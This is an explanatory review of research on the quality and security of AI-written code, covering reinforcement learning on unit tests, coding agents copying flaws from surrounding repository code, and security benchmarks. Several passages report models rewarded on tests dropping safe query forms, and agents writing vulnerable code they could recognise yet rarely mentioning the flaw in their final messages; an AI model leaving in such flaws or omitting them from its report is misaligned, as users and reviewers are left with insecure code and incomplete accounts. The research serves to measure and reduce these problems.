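| SafeSQL | 3B | 60% → 86% | 46% → 8% | 45% → 7% |
| SafeSQL | 7B | 65% → 87% | 88% → 6% | 91% → 4% |
| SecCodePLT+ | 0.5B | 13% → 73% | 36% → 14% | 29% → 12% |
| SecCodePLT+ | 3B | 28% → 77% | 34% → 28% | 39% → 27% |
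| SecCodePLT+ | 7B | 30% → 78% | 39% → 35% | 37% → 37% |
| APPS+ | 0.5B | 20% → 25% | 22% → 17% | 25% → 30% |
| APPS+ | 3B | 50% → 56% | 14% → 15% | 20% → 20% |
| APPS+ | 7B | 59% → 67% | 16% → 15% | 18% → 18% |

On SafeSQL, training on tests nearly eliminated safe queries. The largest model went from 55 working programs to 74, but the number of working programs that were also clean fell from 50 to 3. Broken programs can look clean because they never reach the database, which may explain part of the fall in the smaller models. It can't explain much of the fall in the largest model, because 50 of its 55 working programs were clean before training.

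The type annotations in APPS+ barely changed, except in the smallest model, where the results were mixed. This is roughly what one would expect, since Python ignores type annotations when it runs a program, so they don't affect whether it passes the tests. On SecCodePLT+, the largest model's working programs were exactly as likely to be clean after training as before. Because the model solved many more tasks, the number of clean working programs rose from 18 to 47, and the number of flawed ones rose too.

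The selection formula would not have predicted the collapse on SafeSQL. Before training, 50 of the largest model's 75 clean programs passed the tests, as did 5 of its 10 flagged programs. Filtering at those rates would have lowered the share of flagged programs from 12% to 9%, but after reinforcement learning the share was 94%. One possible reason is that these pass rates compare programs written for different tasks, whereas training depends on how safe and unsafe programs for the same task compare. The correlation between safety and passing may also have changed during training. Drift seems a poor explanation for the largest model, since most of its working programs used the safe form at the start. Yao and colleagues don't trace the cause.

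These figures may not generalise. The models were small even by 2025 standards, and SafeSQL has only 339 training tasks, all about databases, so a single convenient way of building queries could spread quickly. The analyser also tends to flag too much, and the study reports one figure per model, with no range across repeated runs. Even so, a fall from 75 clean programs to 5 is too large to dismiss as measurement error.

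Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found no such growth for a different kind of undetected defect. MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, which some wrong programs pass. EvalPlus added about 105 tests per task, which catch many of those programs. Zhang trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters using the original tests as the reward, and used the EvalPlus tests to find wrong programs that had been rewarded.

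In the main model, wrong programs made up 14.5% of the rewarded ones in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within the noise. The share was also flat in another model and fell in the third. This happened even though, in 12% to 14% of the groups with any passing programs, all of those programs were wrong, so the whole positive advantage went to wrong code. The models had already written the same wrong answers before training, which suggests that the weak tests let existing errors through and did not introduce new ones.

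Zhang also trained copies of the models on the additional tests. For the main model, this improved results on new tasks by only 0.2 percentage points more than training on the original tests. This evidence bears only indirectly on non-functional defects, because the bugs studied are functional ones that better tests catch. Zhang checked all 2,821 cases in the main model and found that just under half were wrong programs. Most of the others were caused by problems with the additional tests or the way they ran. The training runs were also short, at 400 steps, although there was no growth in a continuation to 800 steps either.

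Some evidence suggests that unrewarded skills can improve, too. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a comparison in which reinforcement learning rewarded coding agents only for correctness. The share of problems they solved on the first attempt rose from 35.2% to 39.6%. Two measures of verification that the reward did not count also rose, from 26.8 to 28.5 and from 60.0 to 64.0. The gains are small, and verification is much more closely related to correctness than accessibility or security is.

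### Correctness and quality across models

Comparisons between finished models cover far more systems, including current ones, but provide weaker evidence about the cause, because models that solve more problems also differ in size, training data and every later stage of training.

Huang and colleagues found that LiveCodeBench programs that passed had fewer maintainability issues on average than those that failed. Yet the models with the highest pass rates tended to write longer and more complex code, with more warnings about style and structure per program. Several of these differences shrank or reversed when the researchers looked only at correct programs and counted warnings per line. When they repeated the analysis with 29 of the models on HumanEval, whose problems are shorter, models with higher pass rates generally wrote cleaner code by the raw counts as well.

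Code that passes the tests can still differ greatly in quality from one model to another. On hard problems, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B's correct programs had about 127 Pylint issues per hundred lines, compared with 27 for OpenAI's o3. Most of the excess came from one category of warnings, so it probably reflects a particular habit more than generally poor code.

Kadam found a much clearer pattern in October 2026, in tests of thirteen current models that included GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Kadam measured correctness on programming contests held after 1 July 2026 and compared it with separate measures of quality. A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship:

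| Measure of quality | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per thousand lines | −0.96 |
| Security issues per thousand lines | −0.97 |
| Quality score from a language model acting as judge | 0.90 |
| CWEval, working and secure programs | 0.95 |
| BaxBench, working programs that resist exploits | 0.97 |
| EvalPerf, efficiency by instruction count | 0.22 |
| Mercury, efficiency by running time | 0.15 |

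Among current models, those that were better at passing tests generally wrote cleaner and safer code, as measured by these tools. This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the worry, that defects increase as models get better at passing tests.

The relationship is probably somewhat weaker than it appears from the numbers. CWEval and BaxBench count only programs that work, so a model that writes more working programs will tend to score higher on both even if its code is no safer. Issues per thousand lines can fall just because programs get longer, as they did for o3 in the study by Huang and colleagues. None of the measures in the table covers accessibility or deprecated calls specifically.

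The efficiency results are harder to interpret. With only thirteen models, a correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. Tests may give little reason to write faster code once a program finishes within the time limit, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they give no direct reason to write safer code either.

Kadam's review also includes contrary evidence from Sonar, a company that sells code analysers. Sonar reported that a newer model passed more benchmark tests than its predecessor but wrote code with more severe bugs. It also found no direct correlation between a model's pass rate and the number of issues in its working programs. Kadam treats the company's reports as weaker evidence than academic studies.

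### What laboratories reward

Yao and colleagues tested one training setup, in which unit tests were the only reward. Unit tests are an established reward, and Yao and colleagues took theirs from the published account of DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. But the experiment may not match how commercial coding assistants were trained, since a product may have gone through several other setups.

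Many models learn from human feedback as well as from tests. People compare answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. The resulting reward can favour readable code, but it also has biases. Kadam cites a finding that much of the improvement it brings comes from longer answers. OpenAI has also experimented with rewards for conduct. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas the training did not cover. Their results concern general behaviour and do not establish which rewards shaped the code that OpenAI's products write.

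The premise remains unverified for coding. A laboratory could add an analyser's warnings to its reward, or have another model grade readability. The strong correlations Kadam found might partly reflect such rewards, or might come entirely from shared skills and better data. The scores of finished models aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

A laboratory could find out what the reward changed by comparing versions of the same model saved during training. Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout reinforcement learning. For injectable queries or deprecated calls, this would mean running an analyser on the code each version writes. A version from just before the coding stage would be especially useful because it would show what the model had already learned.

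## How coding agents copy flaws from the code around them

Training gives a model its general habits, but a coding agent usually adds to a repository that already has its own ways of querying the database, building file paths and handling errors. Some of that existing code is flawed. Reading the repository can make the agent's own code less secure or more secure, without any change to the model's weights.

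### What an agent reads before it writes

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works in a loop of gathering context, taking action and verifying the result, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes. To gather context, it moves through the project's folders, reads files, searches for text with `grep` and follows references between files. It does this on the current files, without an index prepared in advance, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026). The file contents it reads, the output of commands and a file of project instructions loaded at the start of each session all go into the context window, the text the model uses to predict the next token.

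Suppose a developer asks such an agent to add a registration page next to the login page described earlier. The agent searches for existing database code and finds the login function, which uses the right framework and table and the project's usual names. Following that example is sensible, because code that matches the rest of a project is more likely to work and easier to maintain. Anthropic's *Best practices* advises users to point the agent to example patterns.

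A model can copy an injectable query from the surrounding code just as it copies variable names, because nothing in the file marks the query as a mistake. The model has to recognize the flaw from its training, while the nearby code makes it more likely to write the flawed version. Similarly, models wrote deprecated calls far more often inside functions that were already outdated.

### Flawed context in completion tools

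Researchers first saw this effect in simple completion tools, as in the SQL experiment that Pearce and colleagues ran on Copilot. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that a single potential bug in the code before the part to be completed cut a small model's pass rate by more than half. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), seven older models completed code where programmers had previously made mistakes, and 44.44% of the bugs they wrote were identical to the historical ones. The models may have memorized some of those bugs from public repositories, so the surrounding code may not explain all the matches.

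Code that never runs can still affect what a coding assistant writes. Programmers often disable lines by turning them into comments and leave them in the file. In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 Python files in which CodeQL had found a flaw and moved the flawed lines into a nearby comment. They then asked Copilot and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, to fill the gap. They tested each tool with both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

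Without the flawed comment, the assistants wrote the original flaw in 394 to 589 of the 1,000 files. The comment raised those counts by 21% to 25% on average, depending on the tool and model. The largest increase was 58%, from 416 files to 658. Comments containing sound code led to smaller increases. When the second half of the flawed comment was deleted, the average increase was still 10% to 32%, so the assistants were not just copying it word for word. Of the 1,000 flaws, 207 were security vulnerabilities, and most of the others concerned maintainability or general defects.

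Telling the assistants not to refer to commented-out code lowered the number of flaws by 5% to 22%, which Huang and colleagues consider insufficient. These percentages understate the instruction's effect, because many of the remaining flaws would have appeared even without the commented-out code. With GPT-4o in Cursor, the count fell from 499 to 390, below the 426 flaws it produced when there was no commented-out code. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Cursor, the count fell only from 751 to 714, compared with 589 when there was no commented-out code.

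Newer editors also collect context that the programmer may not notice. A next-edit suggestion is a change that the editor proposes based on the programmer's recent actions, and that the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how editors build the prompt for these suggestions from recently viewed files, related code in other files and recent edits, including undone edits. It cites a case in which a developer briefly opened a configuration file and later saw its secret key in a suggestion. This continued even after the developer excluded the file from the editor's index.

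In one test, the recent edits built database queries by joining strings, which is unsafe, while the code being edited used safe queries. Cursor suggested the unsafe form in 8 of 10 trials, Copilot and the editor Trae in 7 each, and the editor Zed in none. In another test, the programmer typed a password into the code and immediately undid the edit. The four tools suggested the password again in 90% of trials on average.

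These rates are hard to interpret because Lyu and colleagues did not repeat the trials with a clean history to see how often the same flaws would appear anyway. They also ran only ten trials per editor. Zed's model never suggested the unsafe query in the editor, but did so in 33% of runs when the researchers tested it separately with reconstructed prompts.

### The same task in different repositories

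Completion tools receive context that the editor selects, while agents search for their own. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich, tested whether agents also pick up flaws from their context. Agents received the same task in several versions of a repository that differed only in the related code, meaning existing code that does something similar to the task. In the secure context, $R^+$, the related code is sound. In the insecure context, $R^-$, it has flaws of a kind that the new code could also have. The empty context, $R^\emptyset$, has no related code.

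Their measure is the correct-and-secure rate, the share of generated programs that pass both the functional tests and the security tests. For a context $C$ it is

$$\text{pass}^{\text{sec}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_t\,\mathbb{E}_y\left[\text{pass}_t(y)\prod_{v\in V(t)}\text{sec}_t^v(y)\right],$$

where the averages run over the tasks $t$ and the programs $y$ that the agent writes for each. The first term is 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't. $V(t)$ is the set of weaknesses that the task invites, and each $\text{sec}_t^v$ is 1 if the tests find no weakness of type $v$. A program therefore counts only if it works and resists every attack in the test suite.

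In the first experiment, agents wrote complete backends, the server side of web applications. The 96 tasks covered 24 applications, each in four programming frameworks. One application stores text templates and can import them from a file path, so a careless version lets users read files they should not see. The tests covered seven types of weakness, including SQL injection, poorly protected passwords and missing permission checks.

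In the secure and insecure contexts, the repository also held up to five finished applications that shared at least one of the target's possible weaknesses. The new application didn't use these neighbours in any way, and the prompt didn't mention them. The table shows how they changed the correct-and-secure rate compared with the empty context, in percentage points:

| Model | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours | Gap between the two |
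|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

On average, secure surrounding code helped slightly more than insecure surrounding code hurt. Agents can reuse safe queries and proper password hashing from nearby code as easily as they reuse unsafe versions, and they did so without being told to. However, most of the average benefit came from GPT-5.6 Sol, and insecure code hurt GLM 5.3 more than secure code helped it.

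Each model wrote three programs per task, or 288 in each context, so the losses from insecure neighbours were only 6 to 13 programs per model. Chance could produce a difference of that size for any one model. The results for all three models together are stronger evidence, because each did worst with insecure neighbours and best with secure ones. Both effects also grew as the number of neighbours rose from one to five when the researchers told the agents to follow the existing style.

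The neighbours were also artificial. Sun and colleagues had two other models write them, then repaired them and added or removed the flaws with patches. The fully insecure versions had every flaw that the tests covered, so they were probably worse than most real repositories. But real projects can contain far more than five related examples.

### Real C and C++ projects

The second experiment used existing software, including the video tool FFmpeg and the document interpreter Ghostscript. Sun and colleagues started from CyberGym, a collection of known memory errors in open-source projects, each with a fix and an input that triggers the error. They removed the code around the error and asked the agent to write it again from a short description that did not mention the danger. They also edited similar code elsewhere in the project by hand to make a secure and an insecure version of the repository.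 This gave 20 pairs of tasks from five projects.

One of the tasks comes from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The missing code has to build the path of a new file on the card by taking the path of the parent folder and adding a two-byte identifier. The path sits in an array of fixed size. If the parent's path already fills the array, the two extra bytes go past its end and overwrite other memory. A bounds check prevents this. In shortened form, the code is:

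```c
/* The bounds check, in the secure version only */
if (p->len >= SC_MAX_PATH_SIZE - 2)
    return SC_ERROR_INTERNAL;

/* High byte of the identifier */
p->value[p->len++] = (u8)(file->id / 256);
/* Low byte of the identifier */
p->value[p->len++] = (u8)(file->id % 256);
```

OpenSC has a nearly identical function for another brand of card. In both versions of the repository, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol searched the project, found that function and copied its logic. In the secure version, the function had the bounds check, and the agent said it was "applying that block verbatim". The new code therefore had the check too, and the attack failed. In the insecure version, the check was missing from both the function and the agent's copy, and the program crashed on the test input. In that run, the agent checked its work only for formatting errors. It did not try compiling the code because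 the project was not set up for that, but the code would have compiled even without the check.

Across all the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's correct-and-secure rate was 91% in the secure context and 42% in the insecure one. This was the largest gap among the five models tested, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The smallest gap was 25 points and the average was 35.4. The experiment had no empty context, because part of a C program can't be written without the rest of its repository. Without that comparison, the average gap can't be separated into the harm from flawed examples and the benefit of sound ones.

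The gap is more than four times as large as the 7.8 points for backends. Sun and colleagues suggest that it is larger because the C and C++ tasks depend on existing code. An agent can write a new backend from its specification without opening the neighbouring applications. To complete a function in OpenSC, it has to look up how the project represents paths and reports errors, and in doing so it finds a similar function that is already close to the answer. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in programming languages, types of flaw and tests, and the C and C++ tasks were selected for having a close match elsewhere in the project.

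That selection limits how far the result applies. An automatic search found similar code for only 253 of 804 suitable errors, so many errors have no such template nearby. The researchers then reviewed about 50 of the 253 by hand and chose the final 20. Each model wrote five programs per task, or 100 in each context, but programs for the same task are not independent trials. Even so, a gap of at least 25 points in all five models is hard to attribute to chance.

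The functional check was also weak. Sun and colleagues counted a C or C++ program as correct if the project built, because their short descriptions did not specify every detail of its behaviour. A program that built but did the wrong thing could pass if it didn't crash on the one test input, so the absolute rates are probably too high. Both contexts used the same check, so the comparison between them is more reliable, unless the context also affected how often the code worked.

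The models may also have seen these public projects in training. GLM 5.3's reasoning mentioned remembering the original code in 64% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original source in half of its runs but had no network access. Whatever the models remembered did not prevent the effect of the insecure context.

### Which flaws carry over

Insecure surrounding code could lead an agent to write insecure code in two ways. The agent could copy a particular flawed pattern, or it could treat the repository as carelessly written in general and write careless code to match. The experiments by Sun and colleagues mostly support the first explanation.

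As a control, the researchers told agents to follow the style of neighbouring code whose weaknesses could not occur in the new application. Making this code insecure caused only small changes, which went in different directions for different models. In another test, the researchers made the neighbouring code insecure in just one respect. Successful attacks of the same type became more common, especially those involving poorly protected passwords, unsafe file paths and script injection into web pages. Other types of attack showed no consistent change.

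This differs from what Chen and colleagues found in Codex, where subtle bugs in solved examples led to worse solutions to unrelated problems. The control can't rule out a weak general effect, since even the main effect on backends was only a few points. But it suggests that a repository's overall quality matters less than the quality of the code most similar to the new task. For example, a flawed database function may do little harm to a new feature that never uses the database.

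### How instructions change the effect

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiments with an extra sentence or two in the prompt. In one version, they told the agent to explore the existing code and follow its structure and style. In another, they warned it to be careful with existing code and not to bring in bugs from it. In a third, they asked for security best practices and no common vulnerabilities, without mentioning existing code.

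Telling the models to follow the existing style strengthened both effects. For GLM 5.3, the loss from insecure neighbouring code rose from 4.5 to 9.0 points, while secure neighbouring code helped all three models more than before. In the C and C++ projects, the gap between the two contexts widened to 39–55 points. The example a developer points an agent to therefore affects how secure the new code is likely to be.

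On backends, the warning to be careful removed the loss for Claude Opus 5, reduced it for GLM 5.3 and made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents given this warning also gained less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to follow the style. The warning seems to make agents rely less on all existing code, without helping them separate the good parts from the bad.

Without neighbouring code, the general request for security substantially raised the correct-and-secure rate of all three models. With the request in place, insecure neighbours still lowered the rate somewhat, and secure ones raised it little or not at all. In the C and C++ projects, the request raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 42% to 68% in the insecure context and to 100% in the secure one. The warning and the request each narrowed the gap between the secure and insecure contexts for every model, but differences of 11 to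 32 points remained.

This is progress compared with 2021, when adding the words "in a secure manner" to a comment did not appear to make Copilot's code safer. Pearce and colleagues found that 10 of 25 completions were vulnerable to injection with those words and 6 of 25 without them, a difference small enough to be chance.

### What the agents' explanations can prove

The agents could often find the flaws they had just written. Sun and colleagues took vulnerable C and C++ programs that GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had written in the insecure context, and continued each conversation in two separate copies. When asked in one copy whether the new code contained any bugs, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked in the other why they had written the code that way, they explained in 76.5% of cases that they had followed other code in the project,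 which had a similar flaw.

The first figure shows that the models can usually recognise the flaw when asked about bugs, but not that they had recognised it while writing. It is also hard to judge because the study does not show how often they would report the same flaw in a sound program. Anthropic warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is fine.

The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems about why the flaw occurred. The model writes its explanation afterwards, with the whole conversation in its context, including any similar code it opened. It could easily write that it followed the existing code even if it would have left out the bounds check without that code in its context.

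Changing only the neighbouring code is a much better test of the cause. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 of 100 programs failed in the secure context and 58 in the insecure one, so about 49 of those 58 failures (84%) would probably not have happened with sound code nearby. The explanations from the other three models agree with this result but could not have established it alone.

The agents rarely mentioned the flaw unless they were asked about bugs. Claude Opus 5.5 warned of it in the final message for 11.8% of its vulnerable programs, Claude Opus 5 for 5.9%, and the other three models for none. A separate review step might catch many of these flaws before anyone accepts the code. Anthropic recommends having a second agent do the review in a fresh context, where it sees the changes but not the reasoning behind them. The study tested only whether agents could find flaws when reviewing their own work in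 the same conversation, not whether they could then fix them.

Uncaught flaws become part of the repository, where the next agent may find two unsafe examples instead of one. Sun and colleagues warn that this could steadily make a project less secure, though they tested only single contributions. Fixing an unsafe function could have the opposite effect, because later agents would have a safe example to copy.

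## Security flaws in code that works

Agents write less secure code when the code nearby is insecure, but they also introduce flaws when there is nothing nearby to copy. Sun and colleagues improved all three models' backends substantially just by asking for good security practice, so the models had been leaving in flaws they could have avoided. Depending on the study, a leading model leaves such a flaw in about a quarter to nearly four fifths of its programs.

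### Two ways of finding flaws

In the method that takes less work, a model completes a short function and a static analyser scans the result. Veracode, a company that sells such analysers, has tested more than 100 models this way. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four types of flaw. In each task, a comment describes a function that can be written safely or unsafely, and the prompt does not mention security. Veracode also reports how much of the code has valid syntax, but that is a much weaker requirement than passing functional tests, and a function that does the wrong thing can still pass the security scan.

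The other method is to run the finished program and attack it. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) uses this method because analysers raise false alarms, miss whole classes of flaws and need separate support for every language and framework. Many analysers are also paid products, which makes results hard to reproduce. Since a failed attack doesn't prove a program safe, the share of programs that withstand the attacks is an upper limit on the share that are secure. Analysers can, however, examine paths through the program that no test reaches.

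### Attacks on complete backends

BaxBench tests models on writing the whole server side of a small web application. There are 28 applications, including a forum, an image converter and a calculator, and the model has to write each one in 14 frameworks, which gives 392 tasks. The prompt specifies exactly which requests the server must accept and how it must respond. The tests only send requests and check the replies, so the same tests work for every framework.

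Security experts wrote the attacks and refined them using solutions written by both models and people. Some attacks send malicious requests, for example to read a file that visitors should not see. Others search the application's database for poorly protected passwords. On average, each application is open to 3.3 types of weakness.

The calculator shows how a program can be both correct and dangerous. A visitor sends an expression such as `2 + 2` as text, and the server returns the result. In many languages, the easiest solution is to pass the text to a function like `eval`, which runs it as code. The function gets every sum right, but it also runs any program that an attacker sends. Measured in tokens, secure calculators were about 15% longer than exploitable ones, and secure programs across all applications were about 6% longer, which supports the earlier point that safe code often has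 to do more.

Vero and colleagues tested eleven models on BaxBench in early 2025. OpenAI's o1 wrote working programs for the most tasks, 60%, but o3-mini most often wrote programs that were both correct and secure, on 35% of tasks. Attacks succeeded on about half of each model's working programs. Among o1's working programs, those in less popular frameworks were more often vulnerable. All of these models are now obsolete, and Kadam's tests, described earlier, found that stronger current models do better on the benchmark.

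Two of BaxBench's authors work for a company, LogicStar.ai, but the paper does not promote a product.

### Features that programmers first got wrong

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on existing projects. Vibe coding means describing the software you want in ordinary language and accepting the code with little review. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks, each based on a real vulnerability that a programmer introduced into an open-source Python project and someone later fixed.

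To make each task, Zhao and colleagues took a project's code from just before a security fix and removed the whole feature that contained the flaw. An agent then had to rewrite the feature from a description with no mention of the danger. The project's existing tests checked whether the feature worked, and the tests that came with the fix checked whether it was secure. The researchers kept a task only if the programmer's original version passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the fixed version passed both. They also reviewed the security tests by hand so that a different but equally safe solution would not fail.

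In one task, taken from the web framework Django, the agent has to write a function that checks a password against a stored hash. The check takes a noticeable amount of time, so the secure version runs a dummy check when an account has no usable password, which makes every attempt take about equally long. The agent's version returned immediately for such accounts. It gave the right answer every time, but an attacker could use the difference in timing to find out which usernames exist.

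The agent program SWE-agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 106 of the 186 tasks, but only 22 of those solutions were secure. It wrote working but insecure code for 45% of all tasks, or 79% of those it solved. The prompt included a general reminder about security. The study was partly supported by HydroX AI, a company where one of the authors works.

Kadam reran SusVibes in 2026 with current models and found that frontier agents wrote working but insecure code on about 40% of tasks, close to the earlier 45%. Security may still have improved, because this rate is a share of all tasks, including those the agent fails to solve. If an agent solves 57% of the tasks and 40% end in working but insecure code, 70% of its working solutions are insecure. If it solves 90% and the 40% stays the same, 44% of its working solutions are insecure.

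*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), which appeared in the same month as Kadam's results, reports worse performance. Its 450 tasks cover 150 scenarios, each in three versions of different scope. Five of the six models passed the functional tests on about 90% of tasks. The best model, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both correct and secure for 113 tasks, or 25%, so more than 70% of its working solutions were insecure. It secured all three versions of a scenario only about 12% of the time, so avoiding a flaw in one version did not guarantee that it would avoid the same flaw in another.

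The models also succeeded on different tasks. Of the 450 tasks, 198 were solved securely by at least one of the six models, but only 19 by all six. No model securely solved the other 252. Another current model securely solved 85 of the tasks on which Claude Fable 5 failed.

The researchers chose tasks where security flaws were likely, as Pearce and colleagues did when they reported 40% for Copilot, so none of these rates estimates how often everyday code is insecure.

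### Veracode's scores since 2025

Veracode has published results at intervals since July 2025. Its headline figures are the share of tasks on which the analyser found no flaw:

| Published | Average pass rate | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 55% | not listed |
| November 2025 | not listed | GPT-5 Mini, 72% |
| Spring 2026 | 55% | GPT-5 series, 70–72% |
| July 2026 | 56% | GPT-5.5, 68% |
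| October 2026 | 62% | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, 73% |

The best score on Veracode's 80 tasks hardly changed in a year. GPT-5 Mini scored 72% in Veracode (2025), and the October score in Veracode (2026) was 73%, a difference of less than one task. Veracode (2026) presented the 73% as a record that broke the previous high of 68%, but Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), an infographic from the summer, also puts the previous year's leader at 72%.

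The rise in the average is also less certain than it looks. Vonk (2026) checks Veracode's arithmetic in a blog post, *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, and notes that the company tested 11 models in July and 18 in October. Part of the increase may come from adding stronger models. Vonk found that the 18 models' scores do average 62%, but the October scores average only 50.4% across the four types of flaw and 52.9% across the four languages.

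The spring figures have the same problem. Each combination of language and flaw has five tasks, so each flaw type has 20, and the average over flaw types should equal the overall average. It is 49%, but the reported overall average is 55%. The July average of 56% also conflicts with the averages by model size in Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), which are 53% for large models and 51% for both medium and small ones. Any combination of those would fall between 51% and 53%. The headline and the breakdown must cover different models or weight the results differently.

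The scores by type of flaw are probably a better guide to the trend:

| Type of flaw | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |

From July to October these four scores rose by a little over one point on average, compared with six points in the headline. Some improvement is likely, but its size is doubtful.

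Veracode has a commercial interest in these results. It scores the models with its own analyser, and its July press release recommends several of its products as the remedy. This is a reason to give the detailed scores more weight than the headlines, but not to dismiss the measurements.

### A comparison of four models

Checkmarx, another company that sells application security, funded a study of four models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researcher Ilya Kabanov carried it out, and Checkmarx says it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the study used 200 tasks from two benchmarks, SusVibes and CyberSecEval. CyberSecEval tests short pieces of code.

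The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. But only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to expose. Roughly two thirds to three quarters of the working answers were therefore insecure. The models reproduced even vulnerabilities that had been public before their training.

Kabanov found no simple link between correctness and security. On one benchmark, the model with the most correct code had the worst security. But Kabanov tested only four models, all of which solved most of the tasks, so a link would be hard to see even if it existed. Kadam's thirteen models are a better test.

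### Why flat scores and rising security can both be right

Kadam found that security rises strongly with capability, while Veracode's average barely moved for a year. Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each study counts. The correct-and-secure rate is a product of two quantities:

$$P(\text{works and secure}) = P(\text{works})\times P(\text{secure}\mid\text{works}).$$

A model can therefore raise this rate just by solving more tasks, and the SusVibes results for two generations of Gemini show how much this matters. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of tasks out of 186:

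| Agent program | Model | Working | Working and secure | Secure among working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 12 | 35% |
| SWE-agent | Gemini 3 Pro | 69 | 24 | 35% |
| OpenHands | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 | 15 | 41% |
| OpenHands | Gemini 3 Pro | 94 | 20 | 21% |
| Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Claude Code | Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | 12 | 18% |

With all three agent programs, the newer model wrote more working solutions that were secure, but also many more that were insecure. The secure share of its working solutions stayed the same with SWE-agent and fell with the other two. Someone who accepted every solution that passed the tests would therefore have ended up with more vulnerabilities.

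Gemini 3 Pro may have solved harder tasks that were also harder to secure, so Zhao and colleagues compared the models on tasks that all of them had solved. On those tasks, 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. With SWE-agent alone, however, Gemini 3 Pro did better. The comparison covers few tasks because Gemini 2.5 Pro never solved more than 37.

Counting rules can't fully explain Kadam's result. The number of security issues per thousand lines also fell as capability rose, and that measure does not require the program to work. Veracode's own figures also suggest that more capable models write more secure code, when compared between models at one time instead of as averages over time. In July, models that reason before answering passed 56% of the tasks and the others passed 51%. In October, the best models scored 73% and the worst scored between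 44% and 50%.

Veracode's choice of tasks also keeps its average score low. Half of the tasks test for two types of security flaw that most models already avoid, leaving little room for improvement, and the rest test for two types on which nearly every model fails. Progress on any other type of security flaw would not affect the score.

The company also tests models on their own, without the tools and repeated attempts that an agent has. An agent can look up how a library handles untrusted input or try an attack on its own code. *SecureVibe* (2026) gives some evidence that this matters. It compared GPT-5.6 Sol with a much smaller model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on SusVibes tasks that both had solved, and found that secure solutions more often came with planning and testing aimed at the specific danger. When the code was insecure, the agent had sometimes made a general attempt at security that missed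 the actual flaw. The same pattern held between secure and insecure solutions by a single model. This is a correlation, but it offers a plausible reason why more capable agents write safer code.

The studies also differ in whether their prompts mention security. Veracode leaves it out to measure what users get if they don't ask for it. In BaxBench, a general security reminder helped the three reasoning models considerably and the others little. On SusVibes, even naming the exact type of weakness raised Claude 4 Sonnet's secure solutions only from 22 to 28, and three fewer solutions worked. Kabanov found that a simple request for good practice added 1 to 8 points on the repository tasks. Making the model write down possible threats first raised the correct-and-secure rate to 43–49%. A security review afterwards raised it to 47–56% but took four to five times as much computation.

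Newer models seem to produce code that both works and is secure more often than older ones did, but the share of working code that is insecure has fallen much less clearly. In most of these studies, that share is still well over half on hard tasks in real repositories.

### Which flaws persist

SQL injection has probably become much less common in generated code. In 2021, more than half of Copilot's completions in SQL injection scenarios were vulnerable, while current models fail about 16% of Veracode's tasks for the same flaw. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is rough.

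Cross-site scripting, which remains common, occurs when a page displays a visitor's text in a way that lets the browser run it as code. If a site greets visitors by inserting their name into its HTML, a script entered as a name can run in the browser of anyone who views the page. The fix is often simple, such as assigning the name to `textContent`, which treats it as plain text, instead of `innerHTML`, which parses it as HTML. Modern frameworks often escape text automatically.

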